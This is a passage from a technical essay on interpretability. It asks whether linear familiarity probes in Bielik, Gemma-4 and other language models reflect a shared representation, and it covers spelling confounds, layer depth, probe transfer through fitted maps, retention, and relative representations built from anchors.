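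The Bielik probes transferred between languages better than the Gemma-4 probes, but the difference appeared only when Brzezinka tested them on entities that they had not been trained on. On those entities, the Bielik probes kept 98 to 100% of their within-language AUROC, while the Gemma-4 probes kept 74 to 93%. When the test used the same entities as the training, the probes kept 96 to 101%, and both Gemma-4 models kept about 98%. A probe can do well on familiar entities by learning their names, which do not change with the language.

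Those percentages make the drop look smaller than it is, because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. A probe that falls from 0.90 to 74% of that value scores 0.67 and has lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

Gemma-4 knows fewer of the "well-known" Polish names than Bielik, so its probes had a weaker signal to learn from and may have picked up more incidental features of the prompts. The results therefore don't establish that Bielik has a language-independent representation of familiarity and Gemma-4 does not. Gemma-4's probes also transfer less well between domains, with an average AUROC of 0.74 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger, against 0.92 to 0.99 in Bielik. Brzezinka attributes the poorer transfer to the weak signal for athletes and musicians.

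Trouble with Polish questions is a less likely explanation, because Gemma-4's probes did no better when Brzezinka both trained and tested them on English questions. The experiment shows that the readouts behave differently, but not whether the cause is a different representation or a noisier estimate of the same one.

### Spelling and other shared cues

Two probes can also both succeed by using the same cue other than familiarity, such as spelling. Invented names differ slightly from real ones in spelling, and a classifier can use this without access to a language model. Brzezinka trained classifiers only on short letter sequences from each name, and the best one separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.786. Name length was much less useful, with an AUROC of 0.61 or below.

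The probes' AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 are clearly higher than the 0.786 from spelling alone. But a probe that uses spelling needs only one other cue, slightly weaker than spelling, to reach 0.86. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.786 means the two groups' averages are 1.12 standard deviations apart. An unrelated second cue with averages 1.03 standard deviations apart would have an AUROC of 0.77 on its own. An ideal combination of the two cues would have averages √(1.12² + 1.03²) = 1.52 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.86, the same as Qwen3-14B's probe. A probe in another model could reach 0.86 by combining spelling with a different second cue.

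It is unknown how much the probes rely on spelling. Spelling can't explain all of their accuracy, because they also separate famous from obscure real names, both in Bielik and in Gemma-4 (where they average 0.94). Brzezinka says he cannot fully exclude a shortcut through spelling, because he matched the invented names to the real ones in token length but not in letter patterns.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, are an established check on probes. A researcher trains the same type of probe on random labels and compares its accuracy with that of the probe trained on the real labels. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its success reflects its own capacity to fit labels more than anything in the model. Brzezinka's runs with shuffled labels serve a similar purpose, and his probes pass easily. But a probe that reads spelling would also pass, because spelling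 is related to the true labels. The check also covers only one model at a time, so two probes can both pass it while reading unrelated directions.

Carmichael (2026) raises a related objection in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, that a probe can pass a control task and still only repeat what the model's output already reveals. He studied a different property, the loss on each token, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the actual next token. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, a linear probe's output correlated with the loss at 0.51. The correlation fell to 0.29 after he controlled for the model's confidence in its top prediction and the length of the hidden state. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed 44 to 76% of the correlation.

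The remaining correlation varied sharply from model to model. In Pythia, a series of models trained in nearly the same way, it was between 0.21 and 0.38 for six sizes but only about 0.1 for the two sizes with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. It was 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.09 in Llama 3.2 3B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, yet Carmichael found 0.31 in Mistral and 0.09 in Llama.

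That last pair does not fit well with the paper's title, since training must matter as well as architecture. The Pythia comparison also cannot separate the effect of 24 layers from that of 16 heads, because every model with one also has the other. Carmichael found that the signal in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia was strong early in training, at 0.31, and fell to 0.11 by the end, while the model kept getting better at predicting text.

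Familiarity may behave differently from per-token loss. Output confidence is also less likely to explain the familiarity probes, because the model's uncertainty about its first answer token separates real names from invented ones poorly. But Carmichael's results show that much of a probe's raw score can come from something language models have in common, and that the rest can differ greatly between models of similar ability.

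### Why the best layers coincide

On the athletes, Gemma-4-12B's best layers have relative depths of 0.64 to 0.71, which Brzezinka notes is within the same band as in Bielik. That band is wide, so the match is less striking.

A probe usually works at many layers, because information an early layer adds to the hidden state stays there unless a later layer removes it. In all four Bielik models, the probe's AUROC rises steeply at about 15 to 30% of the depth and stays near its maximum after that.

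For each model, Brzezinka marked the layers where a readout reaches at least 90% of its best AUROC. For the probe, the range shared by all four Bielik models runs from a relative depth of 0.34 to 1.00. For the entropy version of dispersion, it runs from 0.48 to 0.77. The IPR version of dispersion has no range shared by all four models.

The Bielik probe's range covers about two thirds of the network's depth. Two ranges that each cover more than half of the depth must overlap, even if the probes read different representations. If Gemma-4-12B's best layer were chosen at random, it would fall inside the Bielik range about two times in three.

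The entropy range is narrower, at 0.29 of the depth, so a second range of that width might not overlap it. But two such ranges placed at random would still overlap about 65% of the time. Each model's own range is also at least as wide as the range all four share, which makes an overlap even more likely.

The exact best layer varies more than the range around it. The next table gives the best layers for Bielik athletes as relative depths.

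| Bielik model | Probe | Entropy | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4.5B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 7B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 11B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The best depth for IPR varies from 0.44 to 0.85 within one family, a much larger difference than between Bielik-11B and Gemma-4-12B. Even within Bielik-11B, the best depth for dispersion varies by 0.45 between the four domains. If different depths implied different representations, Bielik-11B would have more than one representation of familiarity.

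Preprocessing can also change which layer is best. With Brzezinka's usual clipping at the 99th percentile, layer 22 is the best layer for entropy in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With clipping at the 95th percentile, its AUROC falls to 0.509, close to chance, while another layer still works well. Layer 22 reaches 0.782 with clipping at the 99.9th percentile and 0.731 without clipping, but other layers do better in both cases. The model and the names are the same in all four cases, so the depth of the best layer depends partly on the researcher's choice of clipping.

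Probes for other properties often work best at similar depths. Gottesman and Geva took the hidden states for their knowledge probe from about three quarters of the way up the model. Carmichael's probe for per-token loss worked best at a relative depth of 0.69 in Mistral 7B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, and at 0.64 in a third size of Qwen 2.5. There are exceptions, such as 0.18 in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Still, a peak between 0.6 and 0.8 seems common for linear probes in general, so finding one for familiarity in both Bielik and Gemma-4 is little evidence of what the probes read. Carmichael also found that the three best layers in each model he checked were nearly equally good, so the exact position of the best layer means little.

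### Matching figures for attention heads

The third similarity concerns attention heads, the units within a layer that each separately select which earlier tokens to draw information from. For each head, Brzezinka measured how widely attention was spread at the last token of the prompt, then calculated an AUROC in each domain for how well this spread separated well-known from invented names. To check whether the same heads did well on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, he computed the rank correlation between the heads' AUROCs for each pair of domains.

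The average correlation was 0.56 in Bielik-11B and 0.57 in Gemma-4-12B. In both models, only one or two heads were among the top 20 in all four domains. These figures support Brzezinka's conclusion that the signal is equally diffuse in the two models.

Similar consistency values do not show that corresponding heads carry the signal, because consistency is calculated separately for each model. Bielik-11B has 1,600 heads and Gemma-4-12B has 768, so there is no obvious way to pair them. Suppose two small models have four heads each, and the AUROCs, in head order, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in the first model and 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 in the second. If these AUROCs are the same in every domain, both models have a consistency of 1, although the best head in one model is in the same position as the worst head in the other.

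Consistency also varies more within Bielik than between Bielik and Gemma-4. It is 0.27 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Bielik model, 0.50 in the 4.5-billion and 0.52 in the 7-billion. If equal consistency indicated a shared representation, Bielik-11B would have more in common with Gemma-4-12B than with the smallest Bielik model. That is possible, but consistency alone doesn't show it.

### How much evidence is a similar result?

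It would be going too far to call these similarities no evidence at all. If the four families did share a representation of familiarity, one would expect the probes to work in all of them. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the same result would be if they did not share one. Bayes' theorem puts this as

P(shared | result) / P(not shared | result) = LR × P(shared) / P(not shared)

where LR is the likelihood ratio, P(result | shared) / P(result | not shared). A ratio of 10 makes the odds of a shared representation ten times higher, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

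Similar accuracy is probably almost as likely without a shared representation as with one, because Brzezinka fits each probe to its own model. Models that have read a lot of text should be able to distinguish famous names from invented ones, whether or not they do it in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that the probes have a 95% chance of working in all four families if the representation is shared and a 90% chance if it isn't. The ratio of these chances is 1.06, so finding that the probes work would raise a 50% probability of a shared representation to 51%.

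A failure would have been more informative. With the same numbers, the ratio for a failure is 0.05/0.10, which would lower the probability of a shared representation from 50% to 33%. Carmichael's results suggest that failure was a real possibility, since the signal he looked for was nearly absent in some capable models. The success of the familiarity probes rules out one possible difference between the families, that one of them lacks any linearly readable familiarity signal.

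The ratio for depth is also low. If Gemma-4-12B's best layer would fall inside the probe's Bielik range two in three times by chance, the ratio cannot exceed 1.5. The limit would be about 3.4 for the narrower entropy range, but that assumes the best layer is equally likely to be anywhere, when probes for quite different properties tend to do best in the same part of the network. The ratios for accuracy and depth also can't simply be multiplied, because the two results are not independent. A strong signal that persists through many layers produces both a high AUROC and a wide range of good layers.

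### Comparing neighbours instead of peaks

Layers at similar relative depth seem to correspond in some respects, but the evidence comes from a different kind of measurement. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 2,048 texts, mostly news articles, and recorded the hidden state at the last token after each layer. For each text and layer, they found the ten other texts with the most similar hidden states.

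The similarity of two layers is the share of these ten neighbours they have in common, averaged over all the texts. The two models' hidden states can have different lengths because the method compares lists of texts, not vectors. Rotating either space does not change the result. Two unrelated lists of ten would share about 0.05 texts on average, so any substantial overlap is hard to attribute to chance.

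In one example, Wolfram and Schein looked at the neighbours of an advertisement for a series on training for ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Many of these texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, which may be enough to explain the overlap. But layer 30 of the same Llama model gave ten entirely different neighbours, and six of those were also neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B. An obvious feature of the texts could explain why the two models share neighbours, but not why they share one set early in the network and a different set later.

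Wolfram and Schein repeated the comparison for every pair of layers in every pair of models. When the results are arranged in a grid, with one model's layers along each side, the high similarities tend to lie along the diagonal, where the layers have similar relative depths. In every pair of models, the average similarity was higher near the diagonal than away from it.

Adjacent layers have similar hidden states, so neighbouring cells in such a grid are not independent. To account for this, the two researchers also compared each grid with scrambled versions that kept small blocks of cells intact. Even for the weakest pair, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was below 0.005. Similarity was about as high in the middle of the networks as at either end.

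The layer depths match only approximately. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the two early layers in the example are about a third of the way up one model and almost halfway up the other. When Wolfram and Schein compared an 80-layer Llama with the 32-layer Mistral 7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller.

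This result is much stronger evidence of similar representations than matching peaks are, because models with unrelated representations would have almost no neighbours in common. It also makes a shared representation of familiarity somewhat more plausible, since the layers where the probes work best in Bielik and Gemma-4 may well correspond in other respects. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to Brzezinka's prompts. When Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its own instruction-tuned version, the models' representations were similar at all depths on web text, but much less similar in the later layers on prompts that contained instructions. Brzezinka's models are all instruction-tuned, and each of his prompts contains an instruction to answer in one sentence. The correspondence was also weak when one model received English texts and the other their German translations.

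A more basic problem is that the neighbours depend on the whole hidden state, and a single readable direction may contribute very little to it. In the smallest GPT-2, the direction Carmichael found for per-token loss was almost exactly perpendicular to the direction along which the hidden states vary most. If the same is true of familiarity, we would learn little about it from matching neighbours.

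## What happens when a probe is carried to another model through a fitted map?

A familiarity probe is a single direction, so researchers can test whether two models share it without comparing their whole hidden states. They train the probe on one model, the source, and apply it to another, the target. Before applying it, they have to fit a map between the two models' hidden spaces, because an unmodified probe can fail even on a copy of the source model whose hidden states have been rotated.

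### Fitting the map

Call the source A and the target B. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same neutral texts, chosen without regard to the property of interest. Record each model's hidden state at the last token of each text, at one chosen layer.
2. Fit a map that predicts A's hidden state from B's.
3. Train the probe on A with labelled examples.
4. Use the map to convert the probe into a direction in B's space.
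5. Apply that direction to B's hidden states for new labelled examples and compute the AUROC.

B's labels enter only in the last step, to score the result.

The map is affine, which means that it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix N and adds a fixed vector n:

h_A(x) ≈ N h_B(x) + n

Ridge regression finds N and n by minimising

Σₓ ‖h_A(x) − N h_B(x) − n‖² + α‖N‖²

The first term is the prediction error over all neutral texts x. The second is the sum of the squared entries of N, multiplied by a constant α, which keeps the entries small. If A is Bielik-11B and B is Gemma-4-12B, N has nearly 16 million entries, and without the second term many of them would fit chance patterns in the sample. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 texts, made up of 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each in full and cut off halfway. They chose α by the error on another 3,200 texts.

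### Why a probe and a steering direction need different rules

A's probe gives a text the score w_A·h_A. Replacing h_A with its prediction from B's hidden state gives

w_A·h_A ≈ w_A·(N h_B + n) = (Nᵀw_A)·h_B + w_A·n

where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns exchanged. The carried probe is therefore Nᵀw_A. The last term is the same for every text, so it does not affect the AUROC.

A steering direction δ is a change to the hidden state, and it has to go through a map in the other direction, h_B ≈ M h_A + m. If A's state moves from h_A to h_A + δ, the predicted state of B moves by

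(M(h_A + δ) + m) − (M h_A + m) = Mδ

Ridge regression fits M separately from N, and the two are not inverses of each other. They can't be inverses when the models have different widths.

Suppose a state (x, y) in model A corresponds to (x, 10y) in model B. A's probe (1, 1) gives the score x + y. The map from B to A divides the second coordinate by ten, so the carried probe is (1, 0.1). Applied to B's state, it gives x + 0.1 × 10y = x + y, the same score. The forward map, from A to B, would turn the probe into (1, 10) and give a score of x + 100y, which depends almost entirely on y. But (1, 10) is the correct result for a steering direction, because adding it in B has the same effect as adding (1, 1) in A.

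For a pure rotation, the two rules give the same answer because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. Maps between real models are not pure rotations. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma-3-12B with the steering rule, the probes lost nearly all their accuracy, but the same probes worked well with the correct rule. A researcher using the wrong rule could easily conclude that the models had nothing in common.

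Dispersion cannot be carried to another model in either way because it depends on individual neurons and has no direction to convert. Computing it from predictions of A's neuron activations based on B's can give the wrong value, because regression averages over whatever it cannot predict. Suppose two neurons in A have activations (2, 0) for half the texts and (0, 2) for the other half, and nothing in B indicates which. The best prediction is then (1, 1) for every text, which gives an effective number of active neurons of two when the true number is always one.

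### Retention

A carried probe should be judged against a probe trained on the target itself. Retention is the share of the target probe's above-chance AUROC that the carried probe keeps:

retention = (AUROC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of B's own probe − 0.5)

If B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and the carried probe has 0.83, retention is (0.83 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5) = 0.825. A carried probe at chance has a retention of 0, and one below chance has a negative retention.

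When AUROCs are high, retention overstates how much of the separation between classes a carried probe keeps. For normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.90 means that the class averages are 1.81 standard deviations apart, and an AUROC of 0.83 means that they are 1.35 apart. The carried probe, which drops from 0.90 to 0.83, therefore keeps only 74% of the separation. The overstatement grows as the original AUROC approaches 1. A probe that starts at 0.97 and loses a third of its separation still scores about 0.90, which gives a retention of 84%.

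### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

Sadeghi and Becker carried probes between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little under halfway up each model. They computed each probe as the difference between the two class averages, corrected for how much examples within a class vary in each direction, rather than by logistic regression. The truthfulness probes used true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and the sentiment probes used 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. They tested every probe on held-out questions or reviews.

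Three models give six ordered pairs, and testing two concepts on each pair gives twelve cases. The target models' own probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. In all twelve cases, the carried probes retained 81 to 91% of the AUROC of the target's own probe. They retained 65 to 79% of its separation.

Steering directions transferred less well than probes. The carried direction, here the plain difference between the class averages, had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own direction, and this share was below the probe's retention in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had set 80% as the threshold for strong sharing and 50% as the threshold below which sharing is weak. By these rules, only the probe was shared in one case, both the probe and the steering direction were shared in two, and nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two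 thresholds.

The advantage of probes over steering is therefore only a tendency. On the separation scale, it holds in 9 of 12 cases. All 12 cases come from the same three models, so an oddity in any one model would affect eight of them. The maps also explained only 13 to 47% of the variance in the target's hidden states on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, compared with 48 to 70% on new neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from any difference between the models.

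A carried direction can also be effective without pointing the same way as the target's own. In Gemma, the sentiment directions carried from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own class difference (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), yet they produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of Gemma's class difference lies along directions irrelevant to sentiment. In general, transfer measures a direction's effect in the target, not its similarity to a particular vector there.

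### "Unknown" on PopQA

A third concept in the same study comes closest to testing familiarity. Sadeghi and Becker used PopQA, a set of short factual questions about entities of varying popularity, such as who directed a certain film or what the capital of a region is. They took 4,000 questions, 1,000 from each quarter of the popularity range. Each model answered every question six times and was allowed to reply "I don't know". They labeled a question "unknown" for a model if none of its six answers was correct. The probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, which is also where Brzezinka measures.

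| Source → target | Target's own probe (AUROC) | Carried probe (AUROC) | Retention | Share of steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.945 | 0.910 | 92% | 40% |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.933 | 0.897 | 92% | 57% |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.915 | 0.870 | 89% | 30% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.933 | 0.892 | 91% | 40% |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.915 | 0.893 | 95% | 32% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.945 | 0.928 | 96% | 79% |

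The steering effect here is how much more often the model declines to answer questions that it would otherwise answer wrongly and inconsistently. Retention is slightly higher than for truthfulness and sentiment, and the ceiling inflates it less. The carried probes keep 82 to 92% of the separation.

This makes it more likely that a familiarity probe would also transfer between families. But "unknown" is not the same as unfamiliar. PopQA has no invented names, and its labels depend on whether the model answers correctly, which it can fail to do even when the name is familiar. The models also declined to answer most of the "unknown" questions (82% in Llama, 92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma), so the probe may detect an upcoming refusal as much as a lack of knowledge.

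The probe could also be relying on the type of question. PopQA asks about directors, composers, capitals, fathers and so on, and some of these are presumably easier than others for every model. The type is clear from the wording, so any model's hidden states will contain it. A probe that had learned only which types are hard would transfer well without measuring familiarity. Retention within a single type of question would rule this out, but Sadeghi and Becker do not report it.

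### Models from the same family

Transfer should be easiest between models trained on the same text. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model within each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty that keeps a state close to its original value after it is mapped to the other model and back.

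Chen and colleagues tested probes on the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. They mapped the larger model's hidden states into the smaller model's space and applied a probe trained on the smaller model. Averaged over eight classification datasets, this probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Probes can evidently transfer well through a map that loses a good deal of other information. When the smaller model continued from the mapped states, its error in predicting the next token was 17% higher than with its own states.

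Chen and colleagues looked at thousands of separate features of GPT-2's hidden states. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features that respond to content tended to transfer either well or badly. Familiarity with a particular name seems closer to content, so the good average for other probes is a poor guide to how well a familiarity probe will transfer. Unlike Bielik and Gemma-4, the two Pythia models also share the same training data and tokenizer.

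### A failed transfer may be the map's fault

The largest of these experiments varied the text used to fit the map. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) carried two directions between 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, for a total of 110 ordered pairs. The first direction was for correctness. They computed it from 50 multiple-choice questions by averaging the difference between the hidden state for the right answer and the mean hidden state for the wrong ones, and used it to pick answers to new questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC, a set of school science questions. The second was a sentiment probe built from 100 film reviews.

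For correctness, Armstrong and colleagues report recovery, a measure similar to retention. Its zero point is the accuracy of choosing the answer the model itself assigns the highest probability, rather than chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, that method gets 53% of the ARC questions right and the model's own correctness direction gets 69%, so a carried direction with an accuracy of 61% would have a recovery of 50%. The table gives averages over all valid pairs.

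| Text used to fit the map | Correctness, ARC (recovery) | Correctness, TruthfulQA (recovery) | Sentiment (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| the same, plus unlabelled examples of the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| the same, plus similar examples from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| school mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| *Control: random direction carried through the first map* | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

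When the map is fitted on suitable text, the carried sentiment probes are as good as the targets' own, which average 89.5%. When it is fitted on mathematics problems alone, they are barely better than guessing, even though the models and source directions are the same. A researcher who had tried only the mathematics map might have concluded that the models represent sentiment differently. Armstrong and colleagues also carried a direction that makes a model refuse requests, and its transfer depended on the map's text in the same way.

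Recovery on ARC was only 16% (95% interval −23 to 46%), even though 600 of the 5,400 ordinary questions came from ARC. The correctness direction applies to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the ordinary questions had no answers attached, so the text needed the right form as well as the right subject.

Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a measure they call coverage. The map is fitted with ridge regression, so it multiplies the component along each axis by s/(s + α), where s is the total squared spread of the neutral hidden states along that axis and α is the penalty. A component passes almost unchanged if the neutral texts vary a great deal along its axis, and disappears if they don't vary at all. Coverage is the length of the carried direction after this shrinking, divided by its length before. For example, suppose a direction has components of 3 and 4 along two axes,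 so its length is 5. If the neutral texts vary strongly along the first axis and not at all along the second, only the first component remains, and coverage is about 0.6.

If the two models correspond linearly on the covered text, the expected error of a carried direction provably comes entirely from this shrinking. Coverage for ARC was 0.58 with ordinary questions and 0.83 with task examples added. Across all pairs and maps, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was about 0.7 for correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. Measuring coverage requires no labels from the target, so a researcher can check it before attributing poor recovery to the models.

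Armstrong and colleagues carry these readouts by the forward rule. This is justified, unlike the mistake described above, because each readout is a difference between class averages. Mapping the averages forward predicts the target's own averages, whose difference is the readout that the same recipe would produce there. The carried readout is useful only if the recipe works in the target. It would do badly in Gemma-3-12B, where Sadeghi and Becker found that the model's own class differences reach AUROCs of just 0.60 and 0.63. When a probe goes through the reverse map, the shrinking still occurs, but along the directions of B's space.

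Maps also extrapolate poorly in general to kinds of text they weren't fitted on. Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on one of nine kinds of text, such as mathematics or law, and computed R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.48 on new text of the same kind and −1.94 on the other eight kinds. Even a map fitted on eight kinds had an R² of −0.62 on the ninth.

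This is a serious problem for familiarity because few Wikipedia sentences end like Brzezinka's Polish questions, so the neutral hidden states might hardly vary along the familiarity direction. We would learn almost nothing about Bielik and Gemma-4 from low retention with such a map. Adding unlabelled questions of the same form, about names that appear nowhere else in the experiment, should help. One can also avoid the map by representing each name by its distances to shared reference examples.

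### What a successful transfer can hide

High retention is easier to achieve than it may seem. The carried probe Nᵀw_A is exactly the direction you would get by computing A's probe score for every neutral text and training a ridge regression with the same penalty to predict those scores from B's hidden states. This is because ridge regression with a common penalty fits each coordinate of A's hidden state separately. A's score is a weighted sum of those coordinates, so its fit is the same weighted sum of their fits.

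Carrying a probe is therefore equivalent to training a new probe on B, using A's scores on neutral text as labels. If the neutral text includes many questions about famous and obscure people, A's scores on them are close to familiarity labels. Including these questions helps the map cover familiarity, but it also makes it easiest to fit a familiarity direction in B, whether or not the two spaces otherwise match.

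Restricting the map to rotations makes the test stricter, because a single rotation has to align all directions and cannot be adjusted for each probe. Sadeghi and Becker tried this for truthfulness and sentiment. In ten of the twelve cases, the probes retained 80 to 95%, about as much as with ridge regression. In the other two, which carried sentiment probes into Gemma, they retained 57 and 76%. So for most of these pairs, the models' spaces seem to match in more than the one direction tested.

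There is also evidence that the source contributes information that the target's unlabelled states do not provide alone. Armstrong and colleagues tried to find a sentiment direction in each target without labels, by taking the direction along which its hidden states for 256 reviews varied most. Even with the better sign chosen, this direction was 22 percentage points less accurate than the target's own probe, while the carried probe was as accurate as the target's own.

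None of this shows which property a carried familiarity probe would measure. A's probe may rely partly on spelling, and B's hidden states contain information about the name's spelling because the name is in the prompt. Brzezinka's best spelling-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.871 for Gemma-4-12B's own probe. If a carried probe used only spelling and did as well as that classifier, its retention would be 0.286/0.371, or 77%. With Qwen3-14B as the target, it would be 80%, just below the lowest figure Sadeghi and Becker report for truthfulness.

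A probe carried from model A to model B may measure A's familiarity with names rather than B's. Suppose that, of 100 names, 45 are familiar to both models, five only to A, five only to B, and 45 to neither. Suppose also that the carried probe gives a score of 1 to every name A is familiar with and 0 to the rest. By B's labels, 90% of the familiar names score 1 and 90% of the unfamiliar names score 0, so the AUROC is 0.90. If B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.94, the retention is 91%, even though the carried probe is wrong about B on all ten names where the models differ.

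The score in this example is extreme, since B's hidden states can hardly contain a perfect record of what A was trained on. But they may well contain signs of how famous someone is in general, and fame would match both models' labels most of the time.

### Scoring only the items on which the models differ

Leaving out the 90 names on which the models agree fixes this. On the other ten, where they disagree, a score that follows A's familiarity has an AUROC of 0, a score that follows B's has an AUROC of 1, and a score that reflects only general fame should have an AUROC near 0.5.

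In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), Holmov, Huang and colleagues used a control of this kind for a different property, what a model infers about its user. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income and whether the user means harm. They compressed each model's hidden state into a vector of 128 numbers from which a probe can read these inferences, then mapped the vectors from one model to another with a rotation and a change of scale.

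The transfer test counts only cases where the two models' vectors indicate different answers. For example, if Qwen's vector indicates a woman and Llama's a man, the test carries Qwen's vector into Llama's space and applies Llama's probe. An answer of "woman" then can't be due to the two models happening to agree. The carried vector gave the source model's answer in 53 to 54% of such cases for all three model pairs tested, against 30% with a random rotation, so the transfer is real but clearly incomplete.

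This result is weaker evidence of a shared representation than the control is. Holmov and colleagues fitted the rotation to the average vectors of each answer class, so the alignment depends partly on the models' own labels. For each pair of models, they count 25,000 to 27,000 conversations with different conclusions, but their test set has only about 7,000 conversations. Either they count a conversation once for each attribute, or they also used some of the conversations to fit the rotation.

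The same control would suit the PopQA experiment. Sadeghi and Becker measured how far their models agree on which questions they can answer, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values between 0.56 and 0.65. Given how few questions each model answers correctly, this implies that two models differ on very roughly 10 to 15% of the 4,000 questions, or several hundred. Retention on those questions alone would be more informative than the 89 to 96% retention on all of them.

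It would also be noisier. If a model has a 15% chance of answering a question correctly each time, all five randomly sampled answers will be wrong 44% of the time. Two models with the same weak knowledge of a question can therefore get different labels by chance. Such questions would pull the AUROC towards 0.5 even if the transfer were perfect, so a low AUROC would be hard to interpret without more samples per question.

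For familiarity, the control needs some names that are familiar to Bielik but not to Gemma-4, and others that are familiar to Gemma-4 but not to Bielik. Minor Polish athletes, who are easy to find in Brzezinka's data, are probably in the first group. If the test set contained only these athletes, it would have no names familiar to Gemma-4 to separate from the unfamiliar ones. The second group could perhaps be minor figures from countries that Polish texts seldom mention. The two groups would have to be similar in spelling and general fame, since otherwise a probe could separate them without measuring either model's familiarity.

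## Can distances to shared reference examples replace the map?

A fitted map works only as well as the texts used to fit it. One can avoid fitting anything by describing each name by how it relates to other names inside the same model. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, call such a description a relative representation. They choose a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors, and run every model on them. They then replace the hidden state of each example x with a list of its similarities to the anchors a₁ to aₖ:

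r(x) = (s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ)))

Here s is the cosine of the angle between two hidden states, though the angle itself works equally well. The list has k entries regardless of the model's width, so a probe trained on one model's lists can run on another's.

### Three anchors and one entity

Suppose model A's hidden states have two coordinates and model B's have three. B's states are A's states rotated into three dimensions and tripled in length, so (a, b) in A becomes (a + 2b, 2a + b, 2a − 2b) in B. The anchors are Chopin, Warsaw and an invented city.

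| Name | State in A | State in B | Angle to Chopin | Angle to Warsaw | Angle to the invented city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopin (anchor) | (1, 1) | (3, 3, 0) | 0° | 90° | 162° |
| Warsaw (anchor) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1, 4) | 90° | 0° | 72° |
| invented city (anchor) | (−1, −2) | (−5, −4, 2) | 162° | 72° | 0° |
| Robert Lewandowski | (2, 1) | (4, 5, 2) | 18° | 72° | 143° |
| an invented athlete | (−2, 1) | (0, −3, −6) | 108° | 162° | 90° |

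The angles are the same in both models. For Lewandowski and Chopin, the cosine is 3/√10 in A and 27/√810 in B, and both equal 0.95. A probe trained on A's hidden states has two weights and cannot run on B, but a probe trained on the angles can run on either model. For example, such a probe could take the angle to the invented city and subtract the average angle to the two real names. In both models, it would give Lewandowski 143 − 45 = 98 and the invented athlete 90 − 135 = −45.

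### Shifts and uneven stretching

Angles stay the same under rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, but not under a shift of the origin. If we add 10 to the first coordinate of every state in A, Lewandowski moves to (12, 1) and the invented athlete to (8, 1). The angle between them falls from 127° to 2°, and the probe now gives the invented athlete a slightly higher score than Lewandowski (12.5 against 12.1).

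Real hidden states lie away from the origin. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the length of GPT-2's average state grows from 35 to 379 across its layers. The distance from this overall average to the average states of individual tokens is about 0.8 times that length in the early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times at the last. Subtracting each model's average state before computing the angles removes the shift. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that this correction changed one sentence-level measure of shared neighbourhoods by up to 0.127, with some of the largest changes in Qwen3-14B. Brzezinka tested a version of that model.

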